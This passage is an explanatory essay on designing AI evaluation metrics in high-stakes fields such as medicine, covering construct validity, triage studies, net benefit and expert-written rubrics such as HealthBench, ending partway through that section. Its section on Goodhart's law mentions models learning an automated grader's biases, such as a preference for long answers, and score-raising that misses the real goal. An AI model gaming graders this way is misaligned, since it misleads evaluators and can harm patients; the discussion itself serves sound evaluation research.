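# Domain experts in the design of AI evaluation metrics, and the reporting of evaluation limits

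## What an evaluation metric is and how it can miss what matters

An evaluation of an AI system is a test people use to decide whether to release it, buy it, restrict it or rely on its answers. Most evaluations produce a number, such as the percentage of correct answers. A metric is the rule for calculating that number from the system's outputs. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a metric for scoring the answers, so anyone can run the same test on different systems and compare the results.

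People rarely want to know an evaluation score for its own sake. A hospital, for example, needs to know whether a model's advice is safe, not just whether the model passes an exam. Evaluators call the underlying ability or property the construct. The term comes from psychology, where researchers can't measure intelligence or depression directly, as they would temperature, and have to infer it from answers to a questionnaire. Construct validity is the degree to which an evaluation measures the construct it claims to measure. AI researchers often don't consider it. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) observes that they tend to report benchmark results as if these were the same as general abilities.

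The gap between what a metric measures and what matters is most important in high-stakes fields, where acting on a wrong answer can do serious harm that is hard to undo. These include medicine, law, education and biosecurity. A domain expert has professional training and experience in the field where people will use the system. Expertise in AI does not count, so an emergency doctor is a domain expert on urgent symptoms but an engineer who has built ten medical benchmarks is not.

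### From the decision to the test items

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, an AI system that answers patients' questions. The next month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies, meaning that it recommended less urgent care than the case required. Triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) then gave the same cases to six general-purpose models and found that the failure rate depended heavily on how they asked. Together, the two studies let a reader follow a number through the whole chain: the decision, the construct, the test items, the metric, the score, and the claim that someone draws from the score.

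The decision comes first because it determines which errors matter. A regulator deciding whether the public may use the system unsupervised faces a different problem from a clinic that wants to give it to its nurses. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that when the public uses the system, a triage error can reach the patient with no clinician in between. They add that a missed emergency may lead to a death, while a needless appointment wastes time and money. A plain accuracy score gives these two errors equal weight.

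Next, somebody has to say what "safe advice" means. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a distinction from the social sciences between a background concept, the range of things people mean by a phrase, and a systematized concept, an explicit definition that connects the phrase to things one can observe. For the patients' system, one definition might be "recommends care at least as urgent as clinical guidelines require". Another might add "and asks for missing facts before deciding". A system could do well on a test of the first definition and badly on a test of the second. Wallach and colleagues want the definition settled separately from the scoring code, because people who cannot read the code can still argue about the definition. That is probably the best reason to bring in domain experts early, since a doctor has little to object to once the definition exists only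 as software.

When nobody makes this choice, evaluators default to whatever data are available. In medicine, the default has been licensing exams. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) found in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* that 60% of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models relied on public benchmarks built from exams. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) lists what written exams leave out, including the physical examination, communicating uncertainty and taking the patient's history. Leaving out history-taking is a large omission, because much of the doctor's work is already done when a test item supplies the history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and history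 alone agreed with the final one in 66 cases.

The test items can also be flawed. Ramaswamy and colleagues used 60 short written cases, or vignettes. Half gave only symptoms and history, and the other half added findings such as laboratory values. As Fraile Navarro and colleagues read the released data, the symptom-only cases were the fuller ones with the measurements removed and the correct answer left unchanged. A clinician sees that a patient with known type 1 diabetes would normally have a glucose reading, and that a realistic patient without one has undiagnosed diabetes, which is a different case with a different right answer. A programmer can miss this because the two versions look like a clean experimental contrast. Questions written by experts can also be clearer and more complete than those patients ask, so *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* recommends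 involving patients in the testing as well.

A score also depends on the mix of items in the test. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89.11% accuracy, but 25 of its 50 vignettes called for the emergency department, so a program that always printed "go to the emergency department" would have scored 50%. The 52% figure for ChatGPT Health comes from 64 responses to variants of four vignettes, which cover only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In a supplementary test on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, the same researchers found no under-triage.

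### From the answers to the score

The simplest metric is exact match, which counts an answer as right if it is identical to the answer key. To use it, Ramaswamy and colleagues had the system choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) through C (see a doctor within 24–48 hours) to D (go to the emergency department now). They also instructed it not to ask clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues varied the wording of the four emergency vignettes and the form of the answer.

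| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage rate, six models |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | One letter | 21% |

The researchers scored the free-text answers with automated graders, also called LLM judges, which are AI models that judge another model's answers. Such a grader usually scores an open-ended answer against a rubric, a list of criteria that are often weighted. Here the graders had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore contingency advice. In the 50% condition, every verdict of under-triage was a C. For ketoacidosis without laboratory values, the models typically advised the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, to see someone the same day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high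 or impossible to get. The four-letter scale has no option for "today", so the graders recorded a C, which counted as a miss. A doctor who audited a sample of the answers rated the two from these cases as appropriate and safe.

These results do not rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test the product itself. The models also wrote new answers in each format, so part of the difference may come from the advice rather than the scoring. But a rate that ranges from 17% to 50% on the same four cases is not a stable estimate of how often a system fails.

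The answer key can also be wrong, or at least open to dispute. The auditing doctor disagreed with the key's answer that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler, had to go to the emergency department immediately. The doctor's choice of urgency fell within the key's accepted range for only six of 15 contested answers. Only one doctor reviewed the sample, which was deliberately difficult, so the proportion means little. But the disagreements show that some of what a benchmark records as model error may be disagreement between clinicians, which only a clinician is in a position to spot.

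Combining the verdicts into a score involves further choices. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that 77.3% of ChatGPT-5.5's 150 answers to respiratory questions matched the reference level of urgency exactly, and that 88.7% matched when neighbouring levels that the researchers had declared acceptable in advance also counted. Under-triage was 4.7% overall but 8% (four of 50 answers) among high-risk cases. If the answers are independent, the 95% confidence interval for that 8% runs from roughly 3% to 19%, which includes both tolerable and alarming rates.

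### From the score to the claim

The last link is external validity, the degree to which results under test conditions hold in real use. There is direct evidence that external validity can be very poor for the patients' system.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, while four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. Given the full scenarios, three language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. The researchers then recruited 1,298 members of the British public and gave some of them one of the same models to consult. These participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than a control group who used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches. In 16 of 30 sampled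 transcripts, the participant's first message left out important facts. When the model did mention a relevant condition, participants often didn't include it in their final answer.

Standard tests gave little warning of this. In several cases, models scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions for which participants scored below 20%. AI-simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their results predicted the participants' results weakly or not at all. The models date from 2024, and current ones may be better at drawing out the missing facts, so the 34.5% figure may not apply to them. Outdated evidence is a general problem in this field. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) found that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months before the trial's publication. The experiment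 still shows that a model's score on its own does not establish how well it performs when patients use it, which has to be measured separately.

Alaa and colleagues checked the exam itself against hospital records. They matched each question in MedQA, a benchmark made from US medical licensing questions, with ten real cases that turned on the same drug or diagnosis, and calculated

α = P(correct on the real case | correct on the matching exam question).

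α would be 1 if the exam predicted practice perfectly, and would equal the model's ordinary accuracy on real cases if the exam predicted nothing. GPT-4 scored 71% on the exam and 28% on the real cases, with an α of 0.29, so a correct exam answer was almost no help in predicting whether it would get a matching real case right. These models are old too, the matching was rough, and GPT-4 often gave no answer on real notes. The method is less dated than the results, and any hospital with records could repeat it on a current model.

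The ranking of systems can depend on the test. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) contrasts two earlier studies. In one, general-purpose models beat specialised clinical tools on medical benchmarks. In the other, doctors graded answers to real questions from practice in their own specialty, and a specialised tool came first. A buyer who had seen only the first study would have had reason to choose a general-purpose model.

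Good advice may still change little for patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial with 9,691 patients in Kenya. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI help and 2.0% of the others, and the difference was not significant after adjustment. The assistance was safe, and any benefit was probably modest. Benchmark designers often don't address whether their scores relate to clinical performance. This was true of 45% of the 56 medical benchmarks that *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) covers.

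### How common the gaps are

The same problem appears outside medicine. The broadest survey is *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), whose first author also led the experiment with the British public. The survey started with 46,114 papers from six leading AI conferences and selected 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models, which 29 experts in machine learning and language processing then coded.

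Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, covering ideas such as "harmlessness" that have many possible meanings or no clear one. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Exact match was the most common metric, and 40.7% used nothing else. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest cannot tell whether one model's lead is real or due to chance. A larger share, 53.4%, gave some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

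These percentages are approximate because reviewers agreed only moderately on how to code the papers. When second reviewers recoded 46 of them, agreement averaged 0.52 after correcting for chance, where 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks published in specialist journals or released by companies without peer review. Its reviewers were experts in AI, so they could judge whether a medical benchmark defined what it was meant to measure, but they were less able to judge whether a doctor would accept that definition.

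The review ends with eight recommendations:

- define the phenomenon, including what the test leaves out;
- measure only that phenomenon, and check whether the answer format affects the result;
- choose items that represent the whole task;
- state the limits of any reused data;
- prepare for contamination, which occurs when test items end up in a model's training data;
- use statistics to compare models;
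- analyse the errors;
- justify the validity of the whole.

Engineers and statisticians can handle contamination and statistics. In a high-stakes field, it is hard to define the phenomenon, choose representative items and interpret the errors well without someone who has practised in that field. The reviewers apply their list to GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, and judge the benchmark generally valid for school arithmetic. They are more wary of treating its scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

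### When the metric becomes a target

Another kind of error appears once people have a reason to raise the score. Economists call this Goodhart's law and social scientists call it Campbell's law. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, quotes the popular version: "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure." His example is a teacher who notices that pupils who ask questions learn more, and starts giving marks for questions. Pupils then ask more questions, including ones that get in the way of learning. Asking questions had been correlated with learning but did not cause it, and the reward broke the correlation.

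The patients' system could have the same problem. Suppose a developer wants to bring down the 52%. The easiest method is to send everyone who wheezes to the emergency department. Under-triage of asthma would fall to zero, and the metric would improve. But an emergency doctor would object at once, because the waiting rooms would fill with people who did not need to be there.

This can happen without anyone cheating. Bean, Kearns and colleagues describe how researchers who keep trying to improve on a popular benchmark end up selecting techniques that suit that benchmark in particular. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a model that learns from an automated grader's verdicts may pick up the grader's biases, such as a preference for long answers. *Best Practice*, a guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten mostly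 national members, cautions that automated grading also pushes evaluators towards measuring constructs that a machine can easily score.

Researchers still use these scores despite knowing their flaws. The computer scientists in *The Trust Paradox* (2026) distrusted public leaderboards as easy to game, but kept using them as a rough filter because there are too many models to try them all. Manheim's remedies include combining several imperfect metrics, keeping the exact metric secret, varying it at random, and choosing it only after the work is done. He acknowledges that secrecy makes it harder for people to judge whether a metric is fair. For example, hiding a set of patient cases would make it harder to train a model for them, but would also make it harder for an outside doctor to check them.

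## Choosing a metric that reflects the costs of error

Many high-stakes tasks have a right answer, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or whether a patient needed surgery. Statisticians and engineers have already supplied dozens of metrics for these tasks, so the difficulty is choosing one. Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, report 97 different metrics from about 15 years of competitions in biomedical image analysis. They also examined 138 competitions from 2018 to 2022 and found that the organisers of 24% of them had followed common practice when choosing metrics.

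Common practice is a poor guide to choosing a metric, because metrics differ in how heavily they count each kind of error, and the right weighting depends on how those errors affect people. A statistician can calculate the metrics, but knowing what follows a missed tumour or a false alarm takes clinical experience.

### The Metrics Reloaded framework

The most developed method for bringing that experience into the choice of metric is *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022; final version 2024), a set of decision trees for people who test image-analysis software. Seventy-three experts agreed on it through a Delphi process, with repeated rounds of surveys and feedback. The first version predates ChatGPT, and the framework covers only software that sorts images, or parts of images, into categories, but most of the reasoning applies to any task with a right answer.

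The framework addresses three kinds of mistake. The most basic is putting the problem in the wrong category. A neurologist following a patient with multiple sclerosis wants to know whether the software finds each lesion, which is a detection problem. An engineer may treat it as a pixel-labelling problem. Suppose a scan contains one lesion of 400 pixels and another of 4, and the software marks the large one perfectly but misses the small one. It has labelled 99% of the lesion pixels correctly but found only half of the lesions. A new lesion may matter to the neurologist however small it is, so the 99% doesn't measure what the neurologist needs to know.

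Poor selection means getting the category right and then using a metric whose mathematics doesn't suit the data. Maier-Hein and colleagues give the example of a test with 10,002 cases, in which only one patient is ill. The software misses that patient and raises one false alarm, but its accuracy is 99.98% because it gets the other 10,000 cases right.

Poor application means choosing a suitable metric but making a mistake in the calculation. The usual mistake is treating related images as independent. Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, measured the effect of this mistake in surgical video, where thousands of near-identical frames come from one patient. Correcting it made the confidence intervals more than twice as wide for software that outlines instruments, and up to 13 times as wide for software that recognises surgical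 actions. The original intervals therefore made the results look far more certain than they were.

To avoid these mistakes, users first fill in a "problem fingerprint", a structured description of the task with five families of items. The questions in the right-hand column below are examples of what an evaluator might ask.

| Family | What it records | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Problem category | Whether the software classifies whole images, labels pixels, finds objects or outlines each object separately | Do you need to know that a lesion is there, or exactly where its edge runs? |
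| Domain interest | Which features and which errors matter | How much worse is a missed case than a false alarm? |
| Target structure | Size, shape and overlap of the things to find | Are the lesions often only a few pixels across? |
| Data set | How common each class is, how reliable the labels are, whether cases are related | Is the disease as common in this test set as in your clinic? |
| Algorithm output | What the software produces, such as a score for each class | Does it give a probability or only a yes or no? |

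An engineer can answer the last question alone, but the others need at least some input from a doctor or biologist. Maier-Hein and colleagues compare a radiotherapist, who needs the exact contour of a tumour, with a biologist tracking cells, who mainly needs the position of each cell's centre. They should use different metrics, even if they use the same neural network.

The answers then determine the path through a flowchart. For whole-image classification, the user first considers a metric that covers all classes at once, then one for each class separately, then one that does not depend on a particular cut-off, and finally, if the probabilities themselves matter, a check on whether they are accurate. The result is usually a small set of metrics. Where some confusions are worse than others, the general recommendation is expected cost:

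expected cost = the sum, over every pair of right answer and given answer, of (share of cases with that pair) × (cost of that error).

If every error costs 1, the average cost per case is the error rate. The four-letter triage scale in the ChatGPT Health test shows why someone might want to give errors different costs. A doctor could assign a high cost to telling a patient with ketoacidosis to wait at home, a lower one to sending that patient to a clinic within two days, and a still lower one to sending a patient with a cold to hospital.

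Maier-Hein and colleagues assume that answering the fingerprint's questions takes domain expertise, while getting from the answers to a metric mostly does not. This division of labour is sensible because a radiologist can shape the evaluation without learning statistics, and the engineer no longer has to guess what the radiologist cares about. But the user has to work out the costs of error beforehand, which is the hardest part.

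The recommendations are also difficult to check. Maier-Hein and colleagues acknowledge that no ground truth exists for the "best" metric, so they relied on consensus, public feedback and worked examples. At most 7% of the group disagreed with any component in the final vote. However, 66% of the experts had a technical background, 24% a mixed one and only 7% a clinical one. Their agreement is good evidence that the mathematics is right, but weaker evidence that the fingerprint contains every question a clinician would want to ask.

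### A small target and the Dice score

The size of the target is in the fingerprint because of metrics like the Dice score, the usual measure of how well software has outlined something. If A is the set of pixels that an expert marked and B is the set that the software marked, then

Dice = 2|A∩B| / (|A| + |B|),

where the bars mean "number of pixels in". The score is 1 if the two outlines are identical and 0 if they don't overlap.

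Suppose the software misses one pixel of a target and gets everything else right. On a 4-pixel target, it marks 3 of the 4 and gets a Dice score of 2 × 3 / (4 + 3) = 0.857. On a 400-pixel target, it gets 2 × 399 / (400 + 399) = 0.999. The first score looks mediocre and the second nearly perfect, though the error is one pixel in both cases. Two radiologists outlining a tiny lesion could easily differ by one pixel, so 0.857 may be as good as a second radiologist would get. Only people who know how experts draw these outlines can judge whether the lost 0.143 matters.

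The Dice score also doesn't depend on where an error is. A missing pixel beside the optic nerve lowers the score as much as one beside healthy muscle. Maier-Hein and colleagues still recommend overlap metrics such as Dice by default, because people understand them, but advise adding a metric that compares the boundaries. One option is the normalized surface distance, which doesn't count boundary errors smaller than a set tolerance. The evaluator can set that tolerance to match the usual disagreement between experts. If many of the targets are very small, Maier-Hein and colleagues advise treating the task as detection instead.

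Average Dice scores can also hide poor performance under particular conditions. Reinke, Li and colleagues split the results of a competition in outlining surgical instruments by what was happening in the picture. In frames where instruments crossed, the median score fell by 0.34, and for one algorithm by 0.52, although the overall averages had suggested stable performance. A surgeon would know to ask about crossing instruments, smoke and blood before looking at any average.

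### Use of the framework since 2022

The developers have released code for all the recommended metrics and an online tool that leads users through the questions. The surgical work extends the original framework from still images to video, which took three years and 92 experts, including surgeons. Metrics for video need to take time into account. For example, software whose predictions flicker between two phases of an operation can have higher accuracy than software with steadier predictions, but would be hard to use in an operating theatre.

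There is little sign yet that publishing good advice about metrics has changed practice. Reinke, Li and colleagues reviewed 46 surgical AI papers from the field's leading conference in 2023. Only 30% properly justified their choice of metric, 20% relied on the metric's popularity alone, and in 80% it was unclear whether anyone had considered clinical relevance. A simpler check of 89 papers from the 2025 conference gave broadly similar results. Surgical video is a small field, and practice may have changed faster in other kinds of imaging.

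### Net benefit and the price of a false alarm

Most high-stakes tests trade missed cases against false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. Model A finds 90 of them and raises 200 false alarms, while Model B finds 60 and raises 50. Model A correctly classifies 90 ill and 700 healthy patients, so its accuracy is 79%. Model B correctly classifies 60 ill and 850 healthy patients, so its accuracy is 91%. Anyone choosing by accuracy would pick B, even though it misses 40 ill patients and A misses 10.

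Whether that is a mistake depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed case. A finds 30 more ill patients than B but raises 150 more false alarms, or five for each extra patient found. A is therefore better if missing a case does more harm than five false alarms. Accuracy treats the two errors as equally bad, which few doctors would accept for a serious disease.

Net benefit is a metric that makes the exchange rate explicit:

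net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p).

Here n is the number of patients, TP (true positives) is the number of ill patients found, and FP (false positives) is the number of false alarms. The threshold probability, p, is the risk of disease at which a clinician would be undecided between acting and waiting. At that risk, p (the chance of helping) times the benefit of treating an ill patient equals 1 − p (the chance of acting needlessly) times the harm of acting needlessly. The harm is therefore p/(1 − p) times the benefit. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, an early paper on the method, gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. For him, a missed cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

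The next table gives the net benefit per 1,000 patients of the two models and of treating everyone without using a model. Treating nobody always has a net benefit of 0.

| Threshold p | False alarms accepted per case found | Model A | Model B | Treat everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 88.0 | 59.5 | 90.9 |
| 5% | 19 | 79.5 | 57.4 | 52.6 |
| 10% | 9 | 67.8 | 54.4 | 0 |
| 16.7% | 5 | 50.0 | 50.0 | −80.0 |
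| 20% | 4 | 40.0 | 47.5 | −125.0 |
| 40% | 1.5 | −43.3 | 26.7 | −500.0 |

The models and patients are the same in every row, and only the clinical judgement changes. Depending on that judgement, the best choice is A or B, or both are a waste of money.

That judgement depends on what the clinician will do after an alarm. For a blood test after a hip or knee replacement, *Utility of pre‐operative haemoglobin concentration to guide peri‐operative blood tests* considers thresholds from 0.1% to 1%, which means accepting between 999 and 99 unnecessary tests for each one needed. At those thresholds, testing everyone would beat both models in the table. The thresholds proposed for surgery are higher. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, describe ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour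 is malignant and so helps surgeons decide how extensively to operate. Clinicians from several countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%. At 5%, a surgeon would accept 19 unnecessary advanced operations to treat one malignant tumour properly, and at 40% only 1.5.

Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX on 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, the model flagged 414 of the women with malignant tumours and 164 with benign ones, for a net benefit of 414/894 − (164/894)/9 = 0.44. Offering all 894 women advanced surgery would have a net benefit of about 0.43. The model's advantage is small at this threshold because about half of the women had cancer and the threshold already favours operating. The model's accuracy of 79% does not show how little it improves on offering everyone surgery.

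Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 measures and warned against 15 of them, including accuracy and the F1 score, a popular average of two detection rates that does not directly count correctly cleared patients. They also corrected ADNEX's probabilities, which had been too low for these women. The corrected model estimated risk better, but most of the summary measures based on counting right and wrong classifications got markedly worse, so a developer who relied on them would have rejected the better model.

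Accuracy is especially misleading when the condition is rare. Washton and Toma (2026), in *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, trained models to identify people who had misused prescription opioids. The model with the highest accuracy, 86.7%, missed 61.5% of the people who had misused them. Only 11.7% of the people in the survey data had misused opioids, so a model that always answered "no" would have been about 88% accurate.

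The same trade-off arises outside medicine. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives the example of a company that uses AI to screen job applicants. If the company is worried about missing good candidates, it should favour recall, the share of good candidates that the system finds. Precision, the share of selected candidates who are good, is the better choice if the company wants to keep out unqualified ones.

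### A sepsis alarm in use

Hospitals have bought systems based on a metric that left out what their staff most needed to know. Reinke, Li and colleagues list several cases, including software that helps doctors spot polyps during a colonoscopy. The software had improved detection metrics, but in a trial in community practice, doctors using it did not find more clinically important growths, while irrelevant findings increased and procedures took longer.

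The Epic Sepsis Model, also on their list, is the clearest case. It came with Epic's widely used hospital records software and warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

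*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At an alert threshold within the range that Epic recommended, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%). It raised about seven false alarms for each sepsis case it found.

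Those figures probably overstate the model's usefulness. Doctors don't need a warning about a patient they are already treating, and the model flagged someone with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time in only 183 stays. If those were the only useful alerts, staff had to deal with 37 others for each one. Epic has since overhauled the model, so the numbers describe an older version.

Part of the failure was that the developer's AUROC was not reproduced at another hospital. But even a correct AUROC would not have shown how many patients the alarm would miss, because the metric depends only on the order of the risk scores, not on the score at which the alarm goes off. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, although doctors following the model would then not recommend advanced surgery even for women at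 extremely high risk. AUROC is a reasonable way to compare how well models rank patients, but a hospital deciding whether to switch on an alarm also needs the number of missed cases and false alarms at the alert level it will use. It also needs nurses and doctors to judge whether that trade-off is acceptable.

### Whether experts can state an exchange rate

All this assumes someone can say how many false alarms finding one case is worth. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces net benefit to a formula by Peirce that assigns a "profit" to each correct alarm and a "loss" to each false one. The paper objects that in most applications these quantities are unknown and impossible to measure.

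In *Determinants of Physicians’ Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm*, Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues (2025) think it unlikely that family doctors deliberately weigh costs and benefits when deciding whether to refer a patient. On their account, doctors work from the gist of a case ("this risk is high") and from rules of thumb such as "better safe than sorry". A doctor who decides this way may still give a number for the trade-off when asked, without ever having used it to decide.

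The objection is serious, but it doesn't favour accuracy or any other standard metric, since these also fix an exchange rate, without anyone's input. Evaluators also don't usually need an exact figure. To choose between models A and B, a clinician only has to say whether finding a case is worth more or fewer than five false alarms. ADNEX had a higher net benefit than operating extensively on everyone or on no one at every threshold from 5% to 40%, so the clinicians could disagree about the threshold within that range and still agree that the model was useful. This is why statisticians plot decision curves, which show net benefit over a range of thresholds. Someone still has to choose the range, and researchers sometimes just assume it. *Clinical setting-dependent diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence and store-and-forward diabetic retinopathy screening*, for instance, tries weights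 of 10 to 1 and 20 to 1 for missed disease against needless referral.

Some evidence also suggests that doctors have stable thresholds, whether or not they can state them. In earlier work by Kostopoulou's group, 165 British family doctors judged imaginary patients with possible bowel cancer and, about a year apart, others with possible cancer of the upper digestive tract. Doctors who referred more readily in one study tended to do so in the other, but their skill at judging which patients to refer was not correlated between the studies. An evaluator could therefore estimate the exchange rate from doctors' decisions. However, those decisions also reflect habit, fear of complaints and the length of the waiting list, which a hospital may not want to build into its metric.

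The simplest alternative is to ask experts directly how bad they consider each kind of error. In the 2025 study, 200 family doctors stated how many referrals of patients without cancer they would accept for each cancer found. They also rated separately how bad it was to miss a cancer and how bad it was to refer someone needlessly. The gap between the two ratings only weakly predicted their earlier decisions about imaginary patients. A gap 100 points wider went with a shift of 0.4 points on a five-point scale of willingness to refer.

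In a discrete choice experiment, participants choose repeatedly between two options that differ in known ways, and researchers infer the trade-off they would accept without asking them for a number. Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, gave 75 patients and 50 healthcare professionals a choice between two versions of a bowel scan. The standard scan found 85% of cancers and the enhanced one 95%, which meant one extra cancer detected for every 5,000 people screened. The enhanced scan also raised more false alarms, each leading to an unnecessary colonoscopy. The researchers varied the number of false alarms to find the point at which each participant would give up the better detection.

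| Extra false alarms accepted for one more | Patients (median) | Professionals (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 4,250 | 1,250 |
| Polyp | 22 | 6 |

The participants had learned that a colonoscopy perforates the bowel in about one case in 500, so 4,250 unnecessary colonoscopies for one extra cancer found would, taken literally, mean eight or nine perforations. A quarter of the participants refused to give up the extra cancer detection even at 4,250, the largest number offered, and most of those who refused were patients. When the researchers explained the harms again, about a third of those who had refused changed their minds, which suggests that some had not understood the numbers.

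Converting choices to exchange rates adds another uncertainty. Patients would let the scan's specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears, fall by 85 percentage points for cancer and 55 for polyps. Those limits are fairly close, and the gap between the exchange rates, 4,250 for cancer and 22 for polyps, arises mostly because polyps are 125 times as common as cancer in the calculation. Participants saw both percentages and counts, so it is hard to know which they were weighing. The finding that people value a detected cancer far above a false alarm looks solid, but the exact rate is less certain.

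The wording of an error rate may also affect people's preferences. In *Preferences for multi-cancer tests (MCTs) in primary care*, family doctors read that a patient's risk of cancer after a positive test was 20%, while members of the public read that the test "gets it wrong 8 out of 10 times", which is the same fact but sounds much worse. An evaluator also cannot assume that patients tolerate more false alarms than professionals do. In *Preferences of Pregnant Women and Healthcare Professionals on First‐Trimester Ultrasound Screening*, pregnant women gave detection and false alarms almost equal importance, and professionals leaned slightly more towards detection than the women did.

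Swing weighting combines several metrics into one score. The expert imagines each metric rising from its worst plausible value to its best, gives the most valuable rise 100 points, and scores the others relative to it. Dividing each score by the total gives the weights, so scores of 100, 60 and 40 become 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Experts judge specific improvements because they can't clearly say how important detection is without knowing how much it would improve. Washton and Toma describe the method for opioid screening, but their five experts are hypothetical profiles, so the exercise doesn't show whether real clinicians could apply it consistently.

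Sometimes a public body has already made the judgement. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence uses a 3% risk of cancer as its threshold for urgent referral, which means accepting about 32 needless referrals for each cancer found. A developer testing a referral tool for British family doctors could start from that figure and ask doctors whether it fits their patients.

Economists can also calculate the costs directly. *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* describes a Chinese study that modelled 1,100 combinations of error rates for software that detects eye damage from diabetes. The most accurate version found 93.3% of cases and correctly cleared 87.7% of healthy people. The most cost-effective version found 96.9% of cases but correctly cleared only 80.3% of healthy people. This result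 is specific to China, and where patients have to travel a long way and lose a day's wages for each false alarm, the most accurate version may be the better choice even though it misses more disease.

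## Writing scoring rubrics with experts

The metrics in the previous section compare the system's output with a right answer, but many requests in high-stakes fields don't have one. Suppose a parent writes that their six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5°C and asks what to do. Two good doctors would write different replies, and both could be excellent. A lawyer's memo or a bank's research report is even harder to judge, because it can run to many pages and be strong in some places and wrong in others.

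Evaluators usually score answers like these with a rubric, an idea they took from education. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes rubrics at three levels of detail. A holistic rubric gives one overall mark. An analytic rubric gives a separate mark for each dimension of quality, such as accuracy or clarity. An atomic rubric lists small criteria that a grader can mark only as met or not met.

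Most of the benchmarks in this section use atomic or nearly atomic criteria, which suit experts for two reasons. If a doctor gives a reply six out of ten, nobody else can tell from the score what was wrong with it, but they can if the reply fails a criterion such as "says that a baby this young needs to see a doctor urgently". Checking whether a reply contains that statement also takes much less medical knowledge than judging whether the reply is good, so an AI model can do it. Doctors only have to apply their judgement once, when they write the criteria, which evaluators can then reuse on any number of models.

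### HealthBench, from conversation to score

OpenAI released HealthBench, the best-known medical example, in May 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped to build it. OpenAI first assembled 5,000 conversations between AI models and patients or clinicians. It generated some artificially, took others from sessions in which people tried to make models fail, and selected for difficulty. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) explains that the model under test has to write the best reply it can to the user's last message.

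Physicians then wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, or just under ten per conversation. Each criterion assigns positive points for something a good reply should contain or negative points for something it should not.

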